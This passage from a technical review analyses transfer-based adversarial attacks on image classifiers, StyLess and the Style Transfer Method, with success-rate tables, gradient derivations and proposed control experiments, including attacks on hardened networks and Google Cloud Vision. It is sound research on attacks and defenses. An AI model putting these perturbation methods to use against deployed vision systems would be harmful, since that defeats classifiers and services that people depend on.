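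They also assume that the content part is much larger than either style part, which fits poorly with their conclusion. If nearly all of an attack's loss comes from content, which other networks share, then ordinary attacks should already transfer well. But in their experiments, I-FGSM on ResNet-50 fools Inception v3 on fewer than half of the images.

The claim that other models' style losses limit the vanilla style loss is also imprecise. Liang and Xiao note that the perturbation budget puts an upper bound on each model's loss. But the bound on the vanilla loss covers only its content and style parts, and raising other models' style losses does not lower that bound. The losses compete only because one small perturbation has to raise them all. The objective also still rewards raising the vanilla style loss.

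The split does support a simpler argument. Adding the eleven losses gives

$$11\,\mathcal{L}^{c} + \mathcal{L}^{s}_{x} + \sum_{i=1}^{10}\mathcal{L}^{s}_{x_i}$$

A change to the image that raises the shared part counts eleven times, while one that raises a single model's private part counts once. This is the usual argument for attacking an ensemble, and it applies to any set of models with a shared part and private parts, whether or not the private parts consist of style.

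Liang and Xiao say they believe that style is specific to the surrogate. They regard style features as non-robust, meaning that a small perturbation can reverse them, and infer that an attack should avoid them. But Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks share many non-robust features, which would make these features a cause of transfer instead of an obstacle. Geirhos and colleagues also measured a common preference for texture in four networks, so networks may share style features too.

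The gap is real, but almost any altered model would show one. An attack follows the gradient of one model, so that model's loss tends to rise faster than the loss of other models. Kurakin and colleagues trained two copies of Inception v3 without altering the second copy's style, and fewer than half of the successful I-FGSM images transferred between them. Tying the gap to style would require a control, such as a surrogate with random noise in its feature maps and the same loss on clean images. A smaller gap for that model would make style a plausible cause, but Liang and Xiao report no such control. They do show that StyLess closes the gap, but one would expect this of an attack that follows the gradients of stylized models directly.

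### How much StyLess improves transfer

The experiments used 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set and a budget of 16. The target networks labelled almost all the images correctly before the attack. The table shows attacks computed on ResNet-50 and tested on Inception v3, the hardest of the ordinary targets. In the names of the stronger baselines, M stands for momentum, T for translation, D for input diversity, S for scaled copies and A for Admix. The last column shows the share of the baseline's failures that StyLess turned into successes.

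| Baseline | Success without StyLess (%) | Success with StyLess (%) | Gain (points) | Failures removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 46.2 | 68.3 | 22.1 | 41 |
| MI-FGSM | 59.2 | 78.9 | 19.7 | 48 |
| MDI | 89.5 | 97.5 | 8.0 | 76 |
| MTDI | 90.2 | 98.4 | 8.2 | 84 |
| MTDSI | 96.2 | 99.2 | 3.0 | 79 |
| MTDAI | 95.5 | 98.8 | 3.3 | 73 |

The gain shrinks from 22.1 points to about 3 as the baseline gets stronger, but much of this is because success rates can't exceed 100%. MTDSI alone fails on 38 images in 1,000, and StyLess reduces that to 8. StyLess removes a larger share of the failures from strong baselines than from weak ones.

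Liang and Xiao's baselines were not weak. Their I-FGSM and MI-FGSM did far better against Inception v3 than the same attacks did in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, where they reached only 17.7% and 37.4%. The larger steps may explain part of the difference. The two groups also used different images and may have used different trained versions of the networks.

Gains were similar with other surrogates. With DenseNet-121, for example, StyLess raised I-FGSM's success rate against ShuffleNet v2, a small network for mobile devices, from 69.3% to 91.4%. Liang and Xiao list a vision transformer among their test models, but their tables of success rates cover only convolutional targets.

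#### Adversarially trained targets

Hardened networks leave more room for improvement. Liang and Xiao tested the ensemble-adversarially trained versions of Inception v3 and Inception-ResNet v2, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate (success rates in percent):

| Attack | Inception v3 (ens3) | Inception v3 (ens4) | Inception-ResNet v2 (ens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 21.6 | 18.9 | 14.1 |
| I-FGSM + StyLess | 34.6 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
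| MTDI | 69.2 | 63.8 | 54.6 |
| MTDI + StyLess | 89.6 | 81.8 | 72.2 |
| MTDSI | 88.0 | 84.7 | 77.8 |
| MTDSI + StyLess | 93.1 | 91.3 | 84.5 |

Against the first target, StyLess adds 13.0 points to the success rate of I-FGSM and 20.4 to that of MTDI, but only 5.1 to that of MTDSI, the strongest baseline. The 100% ceiling can't fully explain the drop from MTDI to MTDSI, because the share of the baseline's failures that StyLess removes also falls, from 66% to 43%. With WideResNet-101 as the surrogate, the gain in points again shrinks for MTDSI, but the share of failures removed rises slightly, from 65% to 70%, so the proportional gain follows no clear trend.

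Liang and Xiao do not compare StyLess with the other way of strengthening MTDI, adding scaled copies of the image (MTDSI), but their results allow it. Across the two surrogates and three hardened targets, scaled copies gave the higher success rate in five of six cases. Against Inception-ResNet v2, for example, they raised the rate from 54.6% to 77.8%, while StyLess raised it to 72.2%. Against ordinary Inception v3, StyLess did better, with 98.4% to 96.2% for scaled copies. These results could still fit the style account, since scaling pixel values changes an image's brightness and contrast, which many people would call style. But on hardened networks, this simple change to the input helps about as much as ten stylized surrogates.

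#### Several surrogates at once

Liang and Xiao also added StyLess to an ensemble of ResNet-50, WideResNet-101 and DenseNet-121. This raised the MTDI baseline's success rate against hardened Inception-ResNet v2 from 80.7% to 94.3% at the usual budget of 16, from 46.9% to 66.1% at a budget of 8, and from 22.3% to 29.1% at a budget of 4. StyLess therefore helps even when the perturbation is too small to be easily visible.

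In the ensemble results, adding StyLess to one network helped nearly as much as adding two more trained networks. With MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone, 59.2% of images fooled Inception v3. Adding the two other real networks raised this to 81.0%, and adding StyLess instead raised it to 78.9%. Against the three hardened targets, the real ensemble was ahead by 3.9 to 5.9 points. StyLess used ten stylized copies of ResNet-50, so it needed eleven gradients per step, compared with three for the real ensemble.

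#### Google Cloud Vision

To test a commercial system, Liang and Xiao uploaded images to Google Cloud Vision's labelling service, whose design and training data they didn't know. They computed the attacks on ResNet-50. MTDSI succeeded on 75.6% of the images, and adding StyLess raised this to 85.2%.

The service does not use all 1,000 ImageNet categories, so Liang and Xiao could not score its answers against ImageNet's labels. Instead, they counted an attack as successful if it changed the service's top label. This criterion is looser than the one in the other experiments, because a change from a specific label to a more general correct one could count. They do not report how often random noise of the same size would change the top label, so 85.2% may overstate how often the attack caused a real mistake. The 9.6-point difference is more informative, because the same criterion applied to both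 attacks.

### Which choices matter

Liang and Xiao varied the design in four ways. They first moved the normalization layer to different depths of WideResNet-101 and DenseNet-121 and averaged the success rates over five networks. Early layers worked best. In WideResNet-101, positions before the tenth layer worked well, positions between layers 40 and 80 gave acceptable but unstable results, and the last few layers were the worst.

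This fits the style account, since deep channel statistics can identify the object itself, and changing them changes more than style. It also fits a more mundane explanation, that placing the layer early makes the stylized models more diverse because the change affects all the computation that follows. When the layer comes late, the models share nearly all of their computation, so they resemble one another and their gradients add little.

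The next experiment varied the number of stylized models per step from zero to ten. One was enough to improve MI-FGSM against ordinary targets, and six to ten worked well overall. But against hardened Inception-ResNet v2, adding one or two stylized models to the DI attack made it slightly worse than its baseline of about 25%, and it beat the baseline only with more than three. Liang and Xiao suggest that such a strong target requires more synthesized styles. Another possibility is that one or two random models mostly add noise to the gradient, and averaging over more models cancels that noise.

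Strengthening the style changes in VGG-19 helped the attack up to a point. Once the loss on unaltered images exceeded an estimated bound, the attack success rate dropped sharply, because a badly damaged classifier gives poor gradients. This is why StyLess checks the label of each stylized model, and why β and γ have to be large enough to make the models differ but small enough to keep them working.

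Finally, Liang and Xiao set λ to 0 and compared changing only β, which scales the mean, with changing only γ, which scales the spread. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, changing β hardly improved on the baseline, while changing γ raised the average success rate by around 5 points. That average includes ResNet-50 itself, where there was little left to gain, so the improvement on the other four networks was probably a little larger. Results were similar with VGG-19 as the surrogate.

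### Why the spread matters more than the mean

One can see why from the normalization layer's gradient. The layer turns each activation x into σ·(x − μ(x))/σ(x) + μ, where μ(x) and σ(x) are the channel's current statistics and μ and σ are the new ones. Treat all four as constants for the moment. Raising x by a small amount raises the output by σ/σ(x) times that amount, so

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{IN}(x)}{\partial x} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma(x)}$$

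The new mean does not appear in the formula, so it doesn't change the gradient as it passes through this layer, though it can still affect the attack indirectly by changing which units in later layers are active. The new spread multiplies the gradient directly. In the earlier example, draw A multiplies the channel's gradient by 1.69/2.24, or 0.75, and draw B by 0.56/2.24, or 0.25. Liang and Xiao give the derivative as σ, without dividing by the old spread, but they draw the same conclusion. Because each channel has its own γ, each stylized model applies a different random set of weights to the channels' contributions to the gradient.

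The current statistics are not really constants, however, because they change whenever the attacker alters the image. Let g_j be the gradient arriving at position j from the later layers, z_j the normalized activation there, and a bar an average over all positions. The full gradient is then

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_j} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma(x)}\left(g_j - \bar{g} - z_j\,\overline{gz}\right)$$

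The factor in front is the same as before. Inside the parentheses, subtracting the average gradient removes the part that would raise or lower the whole channel equally, and the last term removes the part that would stretch or compress its pattern. Changing the channel's mean or spread at this layer therefore doesn't help the attacker on a stylized model, because the layer would undo the change.

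This is a better argument for the style account than the loss gap, because it gives "style-less" an exact meaning and doesn't require splitting the loss into parts. But it applies only at one early layer, and the sum still includes the vanilla model's gradient, which has no such restriction. It also assumes that the attacker's software differentiates through the current statistics instead of treating them as constants.

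### An ensemble in disguise

StyLess may work because it attacks an ensemble of random variants of a network, rather than because it alters style. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks* (2018) had already described two ways to make a large pool of variants, called "ghost networks", from a single trained network. One applies dropout throughout the network, switching off random units. The other randomly rescales the skip connections, which carry a block's input past its convolutions. StyLess does something similar to whole channels. A γ near zero flattens a channel to a constant, much as dropout would remove it, and other values strengthen or weaken the channel.

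Random variation of this kind can improve transfer considerably. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) reports targeted attacks from ResNet-50 with and without random scaling of the skip connections. The scaling was not designed to isolate style, but it raised the success rate of the MTDI baseline from 74.9% to 85.9% against DenseNet-121, from 62.8% to 80.7% against VGG-16, and from 10.9% to 24.9% against Inception v3.

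A closer parallel is FAUG, an attack that adds random noise to the surrogate's intermediate feature maps. In tests by Wang and colleagues with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it raised MI-FGSM's success rate against Inception v3 from 37.4% to 56.5%. That is a gain of 19.1 points, compared with 19.7 for StyLess on the same pair of networks. The starting rates and attack settings were too different to rank the two methods, and Wang and colleagues did not include StyLess among the altered surrogates or ensembles they tested. But the similar gains make it harder to attribute StyLess's improvement to style in particular.

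StyLess's improvement may also come from extra computation. Plain I-FGSM computes one gradient per step, or 50 in all, while I-FGSM with StyLess computes 550. Liang and Xiao report no baseline with an equal number of gradients, and the conference version has no supplement that might contain one. Extra gradients have accounted for similar improvements in other attacks. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) examined variance tuning, an attack that computes 20 gradients per step on noisy copies of the image. A simple baseline that averaged the same number of gradients over noisy copies transferred better than variance tuning, and matching baselines also transferred better than two other attacks.

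A baseline that uses as many gradients as StyLess would need some randomness, because eleven gradients of the same network at the same image are identical. DI with eleven random resizings per step would work. StyLess also improved the baselines with scaled copies or Admix, which already average several gradients, so averaging is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But adding StyLess to those baselines also increases the number of gradients, so the comparison is still unequal.

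Style could still play a special role in StyLess even though the method is an ensemble. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak results of ensembles like ghost networks to a lack of diversity among their members, and random channel statistics might be an unusually good source of diversity. Liang and Xiao argue that StyLess is a different type of attack because it also improves real ensembles, but that improvement could come from the ensemble's larger size, since StyLess adds stylized copies of each member.

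Two experiments that Liang and Xiao do not report could distinguish between the explanations. In the first, the attacker inserts the normalization layer but always restores the original image's own statistics, with no mixing or scaling. This model gives the same output as the vanilla model on the unaltered image and involves no randomness, but the attacker still gains nothing by changing the channel's mean or spread. If reliance on style limits transfer, this single model should be a better surrogate than the vanilla one, even though both use one gradient per step. The second experiment keeps the randomness but drops the normalization, by multiplying each channel by a random number and computing eleven gradients as before. If that attack transferred as well as StyLess, the benefit would come mostly from varied surrogates rather than from removing style.

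## The Style Transfer Method: restyling the image at every step

The Style Transfer Method (STM), introduced by Ge, Liu and colleagues in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2023), changes the style of the surrogate's input and leaves the surrogate itself unchanged, whereas StyLess alters style inside the surrogate. At each step, the attacker makes 20 restyled copies of the current image, computes a gradient on each and averages the gradients. The copies are used only for this calculation. The target receives the original photograph, with its own colors and textures, plus a perturbation within the usual budget.

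### The analogy with domain generalization

In machine learning, a domain is a kind of data with its own statistics, such as photographs, sketches or paintings. A classifier trained on one domain usually does worse on another. In domain generalization, researchers train the classifier on several domains in the hope that it will also work on new ones. If they have only one kind of image, they can produce others by style transfer. *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization* (2026) does so with AdaIN and a collection of more than 100,000 paintings, much as Geirhos and colleagues restyled ImageNet.

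Ge and colleagues apply this to attacks. Earlier methods such as DI and Admix also alter the image at each step, but Ge and colleagues think the altered images stay within the original domain. They expect an attack computed over several domains to work on more networks.

The analogy with domain generalization is imperfect because there the images change between training and use, while in a transfer attack the image stays the same and the network changes. Ge and colleagues argue that differences in architecture and random training create a similar "domain bias" between networks. But the ordinary networks in their tests were all trained on ImageNet photographs, so they don't differ in domain in the usual sense. For the analogy to hold, the surrogate's gradients on a restyled photograph would have to resemble another network's gradients on the original. Nothing guarantees that they will, so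 the case for STM depends on its experiments.

### One step of the attack

A separate network, ST, restyles the image using a list of numbers, z. These numbers determine the scale and shift of each channel inside ST, as in the earlier design that covered 32 styles with one set of filters. In 2019, Philip Jackson and colleagues showed how to get random styles without choosing a painting each time. They computed z for about 79,000 paintings, fitted a normal distribution to the results and drew new values of z from it.

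Ge and colleagues simplify this further by drawing z from a standard normal distribution. They justify this by pointing out that scaling and shifting such a vector can produce any style, but their formula feeds the vector into ST without scaling or shifting it. Like the random statistics in StyLess, these vectors therefore don't reflect which values tend to occur together in real pictures.

The attacker then mixes the restyled image with the original photograph and adds noise:

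$$x_s = \mathrm{ST}(x^{*}_t, z), \qquad \bar{x} = \gamma x + (1-\gamma)x_s + r$$

Here x is the clean photograph, x*ₜ is the adversarial image after t steps, and γ is 0.5, so the mixture is half photograph and half restyled image. The noise r can change each pixel by up to 32, twice the perturbation budget. The attacker draws new values of z and r for each of the N = 20 copies and averages the gradients:

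$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_{\bar{x}_i} J(\bar{x}_i, y)$$

The average goes through the momentum rule of MI-FGSM. Ten steps of 1.6 make up a full attack, which computes 200 gradients in all.

For example, suppose a pixel had the value 120 in the photograph and has reached 130 in the adversarial image. In one copy, ST changes it to 180 and the noise is −14, so the mixed pixel is 0.5·120 + 0.5·180 − 14 = 136. The attacker uses the mixed image only to compute a gradient, then averages that gradient with those from the other 19 copies. If the result after momentum is positive for this pixel, the adversarial pixel rises from 130 to 131.6.

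The gradient in this algorithm is an approximation. It measures how the loss responds to the mixed image, but the attacker is changing x*ₜ, which reaches the surrogate only through ST. By the chain rule, the exact gradient would be

$$\nabla_{x^{*}_t} J = (1-\gamma)\left(\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{ST}}{\partial x^{*}_t}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\bar{x}} J$$

The middle matrix describes how each output pixel of ST responds to each input pixel. STM leaves it out to avoid differentiating through ST, and so assumes that a small change to one pixel of the photograph reaches the surrogate as roughly the same change to the same pixel. The factor 1 − γ makes no difference, because the momentum rule rescales the gradient.

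The published algorithm mixes in the clean photograph rather than the current adversarial image, so half of the mixture contains no perturbation. If ST passed the perturbation on unchanged, a change of 16 would shrink to 8 in the mixed image, whereas mixing in the adversarial image would keep it at 16. The surrogate's gradients are therefore computed on an image with about half the real perturbation. This might reduce overfitting or might only make the gradients less accurate, and Ge and colleagues do not compare the two versions.

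### Training the style network to preserve the label

A picture that people still recognize after restyling may confuse a classifier. If the surrogate no longer detects a dog in the restyled image, the gradient gives little information about how to hide the dog. Ge and colleagues therefore fine-tune ST before the attack, which means that they continue its training with a new goal. They pass restyled images to four classifiers (Inception v3, Inception v4, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152) and adjust ST to lower the classifiers' average loss on the correct label:

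$$L(x) = \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} J_k(\mathrm{ST}(x, z), y)$$

The classifiers' own weights stay fixed. Training takes 30 passes through 1,000 ImageNet validation images that the networks label correctly.

This loss doesn't reward a large change of style, so ST can easily lower it by restyling the images less. Ge and colleagues don't measure how much of the style change survives. Mixing in the photograph halves any change that remains. The loss and the mixing both make the copies easier to recognize, but also more like the original.

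### Changing the input compared with changing a layer

We can treat ST followed by the surrogate as a new classifier, and the 20 copies as an ensemble of 20 such classifiers with shared weights. STM resembles StyLess in this respect, but it treats style differently because it has no normalization layer to undo changes in a channel's mean or spread. If raising the contrast of the photograph increases the loss in all 20 copies, the averaged gradient will favor raising the contrast. STM discourages style features only to the extent that they stop working when the style changes.

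The stated aims differ too. Liang and Xiao want to keep the attack from using style features, while Ge and colleagues want more varied images and don't say which features the final perturbation should use.

STM needs an additional trained network and several classifiers to fine-tune it, whereas StyLess needs no training. But an attacker using STM does not have to choose a layer or assume anything about the surrogate's design, and could therefore use it unchanged on a transformer. Ge and colleagues did not compare STM with StyLess.

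### Results against other image transformations

Ge and colleagues compared STM with five other methods (DI, TI, SI, Admix and the frequency-domain attack) on 1,000 images with a perturbation budget of 16. All the methods ran on top of MI-FGSM. The frequency-domain attack was the strongest of the five. It also gives the fairest comparison, because it averages 20 gradients per step, as STM does, while SI averages only five.

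The table shows average success rates in percent for each surrogate. The ordinary targets are the other three surrogates, and the hardened targets are the three ensemble-adversarially trained models from the StyLess experiments. These averages leave out the surrogate itself, which Ge and colleagues include in theirs.

| Surrogate | Frequency attack, ordinary targets | STM, ordinary targets | Frequency attack, hardened targets | STM, hardened targets |
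|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 84.0 | 87.8 | 49.8 | 60.9 |
| Inception v4 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 50.4 | 53.8 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 88.2 | 90.2 | 62.3 | 70.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 84.8 | 85.2 | 43.0 | 49.8 |

Across all four surrogates, STM leads by 1.6 points on ordinary targets and 7.5 points on hardened ones. With Inception v4 or ResNet-101 as the surrogate, the two attacks are nearly tied on ordinary targets. The success rates include some errors that the attacks did not cause. ResNet-101, for instance, mislabels 14.6% of the clean photographs. These errors raise every attack's score but don't favor any one attack.

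When Ge and colleagues attacked Inception v3, Inception v4 and Inception-ResNet v2 together, STM fooled five other networks on 90.3% of images on average. The frequency-domain attack reached 85.4% and Admix 78.8%. Most of STM's lead again came from the hardened networks. Against hardened Inception-ResNet v2, for example, STM succeeded on 82.6% of images and the frequency-domain attack on 72.8%.

Ge and colleagues also tested the ensemble's images on eight other defenses, several of which process an image before classifying it, for example by compressing it as a JPEG, rounding its pixel values to fewer bits, or resizing and padding it at random. STM succeeded 82.0% of the time on average, compared with 72.4% for the frequency-domain attack and 61.6% for Admix. (They report 84.7% for STM in the text, but that average covers only six of the eight.) STM's lead ranged from 3.1 points against JPEG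 compression to 18.7 points against a network trained to remove perturbations.

STM also combines well with older methods. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, adding TI to STM raised the success rate against hardened Inception-ResNet v2 from 46.3% to 66.1%, although the rate against the ordinary version fell from 90.1% to 86.1%. Ge and colleagues claim in their conclusion that STM also excels at targeted attacks, but they report success rates only for untargeted ones.

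### Taking the method apart

The most informative experiment adds the parts of STM one at a time, with Inception v3 as the surrogate. Every version includes the random noise. The accuracy column shows the average accuracy of six ordinary classifiers on the images used for computing gradients, except for the noise-only version, where it shows their accuracy on the original photographs.

| Version | Accuracy on the images (%) | Success on ordinary targets (%) | Success on hardened targets (%) |
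|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 91.5 | 52.9 | 18.9 |
| Noise and restyling | 30.5 | 59.3 | 29.9 |
| The same, with fine-tuning | 50.6 | 71.5 | 39.2 |
| The same, with half of the photograph mixed in | 81.6 | 87.8 | 60.9 |

Restyling alone reduces average accuracy from 91.5% to 30.5%, and ResNet-50 recognizes only 11.6% of the restyled images. Transfer still improves by 6.4 points on ordinary targets and 11.0 on hardened ones. This is the best evidence that restyling adds something beyond noise. It would also answer the objection about extra computation that applies to StyLess if the noise-only version also averaged 20 gradients, but Ge and colleagues do not say whether it did.

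Fine-tuning and mixing then make the images recognizable again, and transfer improves each time. Ge and colleagues conclude that preserving the label gives more accurate gradients. Being recognizable is not enough for good transfer, since the original photographs are the easiest to recognize and transfer is worst without restyling. This suggests that the copies have to differ from the photograph while keeping the object recognizable. StyLess depends on a similar balance.

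Mixing some of the original photograph back in helps most, and its contribution has little to do with style. Averaged over all six targets, restyling adds 8.7 points to the success rate, fine-tuning adds 10.8 and mixing adds 19.0, about half of the total improvement. Mixing may help because it makes the copies easier to recognize, or because it moves them closer to the image under attack, so that their gradients are more likely to apply to it. The experiment can't separate these explanations because mixing makes both changes at once.

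Ge and colleagues also tested the parts in only one order. They report no results for mixing without fine-tuning, so mixing alone might do nearly as well. An attacker could then skip the fine-tuning, which would also avoid the problem it creates for the experiments.

### Target networks used in fine-tuning

Because Ge and colleagues fine-tuned ST on Inception v4, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, attacks on those networks are not fully black-box. Information about them can enter the style network. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, two of the three ordinary targets have this problem. In the ensemble experiment, both ordinary targets have it. (Ge and colleagues describe the ResNet-101 target as the "v2" variant, so it may be a close relative of the network used in fine-tuning instead of the same one.)

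Inception-ResNet v2, which was not used in the fine-tuning, provides an estimate of how much this matters. Fine-tuning raised the success rate against it by 15.0 points, from 55.3% to 70.3%. The gain was 14.1 points against Inception v4, which was used, and 7.6 against ResNet-101. Fine-tuning also improved accuracy on the restyled images by similar amounts for both groups, an average of 20.3 points for the four classifiers used in it and 19.5 for the two that were not. ST seems to have learned to make images that classifiers in general can recognize, rather than images suited to those four.

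None of the hardened networks were used either, and STM has its largest lead against them. Excluding the two ordinary targets from the ensemble experiment increases its advantage over the frequency-domain attack from 4.9 points to 7.1. So the overlap probably doesn't explain why STM does better, though it does weaken the claim that the results on ordinary networks are black-box.

Fine-tuning also makes the single-surrogate experiments unequal, because STM draws on four classifiers while the other attacks use one. An attacker with several classifiers could attack them together instead of using them for fine-tuning. On hardened targets, the frequency-domain attack succeeded 80.0% of the time on average with three surrogates, compared with 60.9% for STM with Inception v3 alone. The ensemble experiment is fairer because every attack uses three surrogates, though STM still benefits from the fine-tuned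 network.

### Whether the change has to be one of style

Ge and colleagues include no control that replaces restyling with an equally strong change unrelated to style. One could bend the images until Inception v3 recognized only 38.2% of them, its accuracy on the restyled images before fine-tuning. The rest of the attack would stay the same, including mixing in half of the photograph, adding noise and using 20 copies per step. If this transferred as well as STM, the benefit would come from varied images in general.

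The frequency-domain attack comes closest to such a control. It averages the same number of gradients and adds noise of similar strength, with a standard deviation of 16 compared with about 18 for STM. But rescaling an image's frequency components also changes its texture and contrast, so both attacks change style. The frequency-domain attack also lacks the mixing step that contributed most to STM, and that may be the only reason its success rates are lower.

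Results from later attacks suggest what the control would find. Block Shuffle and Rotation (BSR) cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them, which breaks up the layout but keeps much of the local texture. DeCoWA stretches and bends the image. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, both transferred about as well as STM on average. If STM worked mainly because it varies style and preserves spatial structure, an attack that scrambles the structure should do worse. Wang and colleagues, who include two of STM's creators, say its restyling is meant to make the transformed images more diverse, which shuffling or bending them would also do.

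Wang and colleagues list seven input transformations that came after STM and describe none of them as using a style transfer network. The closest to style transfer is Mixed-Frequency Input, which adds high-frequency components (fine detail and texture) from other images. It transferred somewhat less well than STM. Another, Learn to Transform, searches at each step for the best combination of image transformations instead of using only one kind.

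## Which features carry over: rival explanations

Liang and Xiao want attacks to avoid style features because they consider those features non-robust. But non-robust features are the easiest to reverse under a tight perturbation budget, so an attacker should want to use them if the target relies on the same ones as the surrogate.

### Shared non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks do share these features and that attacks transfer for this reason. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. In a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it agrees with the label on average:

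$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \geq \rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still agrees after the attacker has done as much damage as the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma$$

Here Δ(x) is the set of allowed perturbations. A useful but non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

Suppose the two labels are equally common and feature A always equals the label. If the attacker can shift A by at most 0.2, its usefulness falls from 1 to 0.8, so A is robust. Feature B equals the label for 90% of images and has the opposite sign for the rest, so its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the attacker can shift B by 1.5, its usefulness falls to −0.7. B then points to the wrong label, so it is non-robust. A classifier trained only for accuracy has reason to use both features. By this definition, a feature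 can be robust whether it describes texture or shape. Robustness also depends on how far the attacker can shift a feature, because a shift of more than 1 would make A non-robust too.

To show that real data contain features like B, Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on relabeled adversarial images. They perturbed each training photograph in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, until an ordinary network gave it some other class, t, and then labeled the image t. For instance, a photograph of a dog became a training example of a cat, although a person would still see a dog. They tested the new networks on unaltered photographs with correct labels, and repeated the experiment on a reduced version of ImageNet.

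| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed toward a random class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed toward a class fixed by the original class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The last row is the most convincing evidence. If every dog carries the label "cat", a network that learns from visible shapes will call dogs cats and fail the test. The network got 43.7% right, where guessing would give 10%, so it must have learned something from the faint perturbations that also holds in ordinary photographs. The random version is less conclusive. Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh's finding that traces of robust features in those images can account for a small part of the accuracy.

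To connect this result to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images they had perturbed using a ResNet-50. The designs that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by ordinary ResNet-50 attacks. We would expect this if learning from the images and being fooled by the attacks both depend on features shared with ResNet-50, but five designs are few, and something else about them could explain the pattern. Ilyas and colleagues also allow that there may be other kinds of adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that did not transfer, and networks could not learn to classify from them. So surrogate-specific perturbations exist, as the argument for StyLess requires, but Nakkiran's result does not link them to style.

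### Fragile, surrogate-specific and stylistic features

The argument for StyLess conflates three properties of a feature. A feature is fragile if the attacker can reverse it within the budget, surrogate-specific if the target doesn't use it, and stylistic if it lies in the channel means and spreads. Some invented features of a dog photograph show how these properties can combine.

| Feature | Stylistic | Fragile | Surrogate-specific | Helps a transfer attack |
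|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint grain in the fur that only the surrogate detects | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Faint grain in the fur that most networks detect | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The dog's brown color | Yes | No | No | Very little |
| A faint edge in one spot that only the surrogate detects | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The low-contrast outline of an ear | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The dark outline of the dog against snow | No | No | No | Very little |

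An attack benefits from features that are fragile and shared between networks, stylistic or not. Avoiding style is therefore a good rule only if most faint textures are specific to one network. Liang and Xiao don't measure whether they are, because their loss gap compares a network only with altered copies of itself.

### Slightly robust surrogates

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, changed the surrogate's training rather than the attack. They used versions of ResNet-50 adversarially trained at different strengths and computed targeted attacks on each, with a budget of 16 and 300 steps. The strength, ε, is the length of the perturbations the network learned to resist, calculated as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with pixels on a scale of 0 to 1.

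They also tested how much the networks' features overlap. They perturbed one photograph until its activations in the surrogate's second-to-last layer nearly matched those of a different photograph, then checked whether the two images' activations in the target had also become similar. The table gives this similarity, with 1 as a perfect match, next to the targeted success rates.

| Target | Success (%), ordinary surrogate | Success (%), ε = 0.1 | Success (%), ε = 1 | Similarity, ordinary surrogate | Similarity, ε = 0.1 | Similarity, ε = 1 |
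|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Inception v3 | 43.6 | 73.1 | 55.0 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The slightly robust surrogates do better almost everywhere, with the largest relative gains on the transformer ViT and on CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. The similarities can't be compared between targets, since CLIP scores 0.53 with an attack that almost never succeeds. But within each row, similarity and success mostly rise and fall together.

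A slightly robust surrogate resists only very small changes. A perturbation that changes every value of a 224 by 224 color image by the full 16/255 has a length of about 24, which is 240 times what the ε = 0.1 surrogate was trained to resist. The features this surrogate keeps are therefore still fragile under the attack, and it has lost only those that a far smaller change could reverse. As training gets stronger, feature overlap with ordinary networks declines again, and at ε = 5 the similarity for VGG-16 is back to 0.33. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust surrogate lacks many non-robust features that ordinary targets use, so the attack leaves those features intact. If so, avoiding all non-robust features would be a mistake. More robust surrogates worked better against targets that had also had strong adversarial training, which again suggests that a surrogate should use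 the same features as its target.

Springer and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks may not share many features, which seems to contradict Ilyas and colleagues, but both could be right if ordinary networks share only a few very fragile features. An attack can change the target's label through those few features while most of the target's other activations hardly move, and a network trained on relabeled images can learn from the same few. Springer and colleagues mention this possibility. They used only one surrogate design, ResNet-50, so their results are weak evidence about overlap between other pairs of networks.

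### Surrogates without batch normalization

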